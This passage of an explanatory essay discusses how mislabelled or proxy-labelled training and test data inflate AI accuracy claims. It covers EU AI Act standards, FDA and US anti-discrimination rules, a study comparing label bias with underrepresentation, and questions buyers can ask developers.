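A developer who follows an officially recognised standard can presume compliance with the matching part of the Act. Two of the standards concern labels: prEN 18283, which covers bias, and prEN 18284, which covers the quality of datasets. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute, DIN, prEN 18284 will define measures of correctness for training, validation and test data.

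CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible for the standards, adopted emergency measures in October 2025 to finish the key ones by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). In February 2026, the drafting committee hoped to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed both as under development.

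*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), a June 2025 outline by the leader of the working group, gives some idea of what these standards may contain. It lists a chapter of the dataset standard on annotations, with a part on removing bias from them, and another chapter that includes the "semantic independence of testing data". That requirement would address the central problem with held-out tests if it means that someone must label the test data independently, but a random split might satisfy it if it means only that the test cases must differ from the training cases. The outline doesn't define the phrase, and outsiders cannot easily look it up because unfinished standards are confidential, as ETUC notes. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission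 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

EN 18286, a quality management standard, is already out. It failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments before the committee revised it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions data quality among its subjects. But a management standard mostly concerns whether a company has a procedure, and a company can follow its procedure and still produce wrong labels.

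Developers can now also use international standards. One, described in Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024), gives guidance on organising the labelling of training data. A proposed ISO document on bias in health care may be more useful to buyers. According to ETUC, it would cover how health organisations buy and monitor AI systems, and it lists labelling bias as one of the problems to look for. In February the proposal was still awaiting a vote.

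### American rules

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 10, and the closest rules concern medicine. In 2007, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, issued guidance on diagnostic tests that reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard. Manufacturers who compare a test with something weaker should instead report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". If AI developers followed the same convention, they would report that the hospital's model has 92% agreement with keyword labels rather than 92% accuracy.

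The guidance also warns against rechecking only the cases where the new test and the comparison disagree, the practice that made Models A and B look equally good.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that asked manufacturers of AI-enabled devices to explain how they established the reference standard. A held-out score with no explanation of the labels would not meet that request, although FDA guidance does not bind companies as a regulation does. FDA review partly covers proxy labels, because the agency reviews a device for a stated use and would probably question a pneumonia detector tested only against billing codes. But software that uses insurance claims to pick patients for extra care may not count as a medical device.

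Another rule applies to the buyers. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 regulation extended this to "patient care decision support tools". From 1 May 2025 it required hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A good held-out score is no defence, because the rule is about discrimination rather than accuracy. However, the cost algorithm did not use race as an input. A hospital that searched only for such inputs would have missed it, even though the general ban could still have applied. (Parts of the 2024 regulation have been in litigation, so buyers should check the current text before relying on it.)

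The National Institute of Standards and Technology comes closest to naming the proxy problem. In its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework*, it lists "construct validation", meaning evidence that a measurement captures the intended concept, among the things developers should document. A developer who followed this advice would need more evidence than held-out accuracy, but the framework is voluntary.

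### Missing people or wrong labels

An auditor with limited time has to decide which data problem to look for first. Much of the concern about fairness has focused on groups with too few examples in the training data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared that problem with label bias in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* and found that label bias usually did more harm.

The researchers used seven public datasets, one of them with two different groupings. In one set of experiments, they removed some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data. In another, they changed some or all of the group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged. The table shows how much less often the model recognised positive cases in the disadvantaged group than in the advantaged one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

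| Dataset (groups compared) | No change | Whole group removed | 20% of its positive labels changed | All of its positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult (marital status) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS, reoffending (race) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Communities and Crime (race) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Folktables, employment (race) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
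| German credit (age) | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| ChestX-ray14 (sex) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin images (skin type) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

In the Adult data, changing a fifth of women's positive labels did as much damage as leaving women out of the training data. Changing a fifth of a group's positive labels significantly widened the gap in four of the eight comparisons, while removing the whole group did so in two.

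The harm depended largely on whether the model could tell the groups apart. The other inputs revealed a patient's sex almost perfectly in the chest X-rays, but only weakly indicated race in the COMPAS and Folktables data. In those two datasets, even the most extreme label bias made no significant difference. This agrees with the simulations of undertesting described earlier.

Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when labels are biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training entirely. The evidence for this is weak. With 20% of the labels changed, leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the change was smaller than its standard deviation over ten training runs. Nobody knows whether 20% is a realistic amount of label bias, which also limits the broader comparison. Still, the comparison is a good reason not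 to treat a balanced training set as evidence of fair labels.

Ceccon and colleagues propose that developers publish a **data bias profile** with three numbers:

- the difference in size between the groups
- how well the other inputs reveal who belongs to which group
- how much harder it is for a model to separate positive from negative cases in the disadvantaged group

The researchers use the last number as a sign of label bias. In nearly every dataset, it rose as they changed more labels, although it barely moved for COMPAS. Developers can calculate all three numbers from the dataset they already have, and the researchers suggest using the profile to help document compliance with the AI Act.

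The profile would be a useful addition to a technical file, but I doubt it would catch the errors that matter most here. Ceccon and colleagues picked which of the group's positive labels to change without regard to the other inputs, except when they changed all of them. Choosing labels this way gives similar people different labels, which makes positive and negative cases harder to separate. But a fixed rule can mislabel every similar case in the same way, and a model may then separate the recorded classes well. The researchers acknowledge that the profile may not distinguish biased data from real differences between groups, and they set no threshold for how much bias is too much. They also advise developers to collect several candidate labels and compare them, because test data with the same bias can hide the problem.

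### Why developers leave labels alone

Buyers sometimes discover weak labels only after trying the product. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf observed managers at a major American hospital evaluating five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy, measured against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations in use. The managers looked into why and found that the experts' judgements behind the labels were often uncertain, which they could not have learned from the accuracy figures. In their daily work, experts handle that uncertainty with practical know-how that the labels do not record. The study covered only one hospital, and tools can disappoint for other reasons, such as different patients.

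A developer has little to gain from being the first to check its labels. Suppose two companies sell models like Model B. One pays for a gold sample and finds that its model's true accuracy is about 88%, while the other keeps advertising 97%. Unless buyers ask how each figure was obtained, the company that checked will lose sales. Checking mostly benefits patients, who don't choose the software.

Labels are harder for outsiders to check because developers often treat their labelled data as a trade secret and medical labels are attached to private records. Without access to the labels or the training data, outsiders can measure a model's mistakes but usually can't trace them to their source.

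Published labels also tend to stay uncorrected, because changing them makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Even researchers who know about label bias keep using flawed collections. Ceccon and colleagues used ChestX-ray14 as one of their unaltered datasets six years after Oakden-Rayner published his criticisms of it. They explain that they call their test sets "unbiased" only because they had not added any bias. Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath and OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks are among the exceptions, but both efforts were voluntary.

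### Questions for a developer

A buyer doesn't need access to the model to ask about its labels. These questions would expose most of the flaws described so far.

| Question | Flaw it can expose |
|---|---|
| What is the system meant to predict, and what exactly does the label record? | A proxy label, such as cost in place of illness |
| Who or what labelled the test data, and did the same people or program label the training data? | Errors that the training and test labels share |
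| Has anyone relabelled a random sample of test items without seeing the old labels or the model's answers? How often did the model repeat the labels they rejected? | A labelling error that the model has learned, and a score that is too high |
| What label did people get if nobody tested them? | Missed cases recorded as healthy |
| Among people with the same score, does a second outcome differ between groups? | Label bias that a comparison with the original label would miss |
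| How many raters judged each item, who were they, and how often did they disagree? | One group's opinion stored as fact |
| Does the score include predictions made after doctors had begun to act? | Credit for suspicions that the doctors already had |

The question about relabelling is probably the most informative, but the reviewers may make the same mistakes as the original labellers. A buyer should also ask what information the reviewers had that the original labellers lacked.

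"We don't know" is a useful answer too, because the hospital then knows to pay for its own gold sample before relying on the advertised score. The hospital could also make access to the labelling part of the technical file a condition of the contract.

### The case against heavier duties

A small gold sample can reveal a large error, so cost is a weaker objection to requiring some check of the labels than to requiring a precise estimate of true accuracy. A precise estimate can take hundreds of hours of experts' time, and a small company might have to repeat the work for every product and update. If the law demanded that precision, some useful tools would probably never reach the market.

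Privacy is a harder problem, because checking whether labels are less accurate for one ethnic group requires knowing which patients belong to it, and European law restricts the use of such data. Article 4a, which the July amendment added to the AI Act, allows developers to use this data to detect and correct bias only "to the extent strictly necessary", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The amendment extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, so a hospital could now rely on it to run its own check.

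The conditions on using sensitive data may still make labels hard to check. The amendment keeps the earlier version's safeguards, which Davenport outlines. Other parties are not allowed to access the sensitive data, which could rule out an independent auditor. The developer must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so the check is hard to repeat later. Davenport's group did not try to write a standard for this part of the law, partly because it did not know how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

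In contested tasks, it isn't clear what counts as a label error. If raters from different communities disagree about whether a comment is offensive, relabelling can't make the dataset "free of errors", and a regulator who insisted on one correct answer would be choosing which community to believe. A rule for such tasks could instead require developers to report whose judgements they recorded and how often those people disagreed. Developers who kept each rater's answer could do this with little extra work, but those who kept only the majority vote would have to collect the ratings again.
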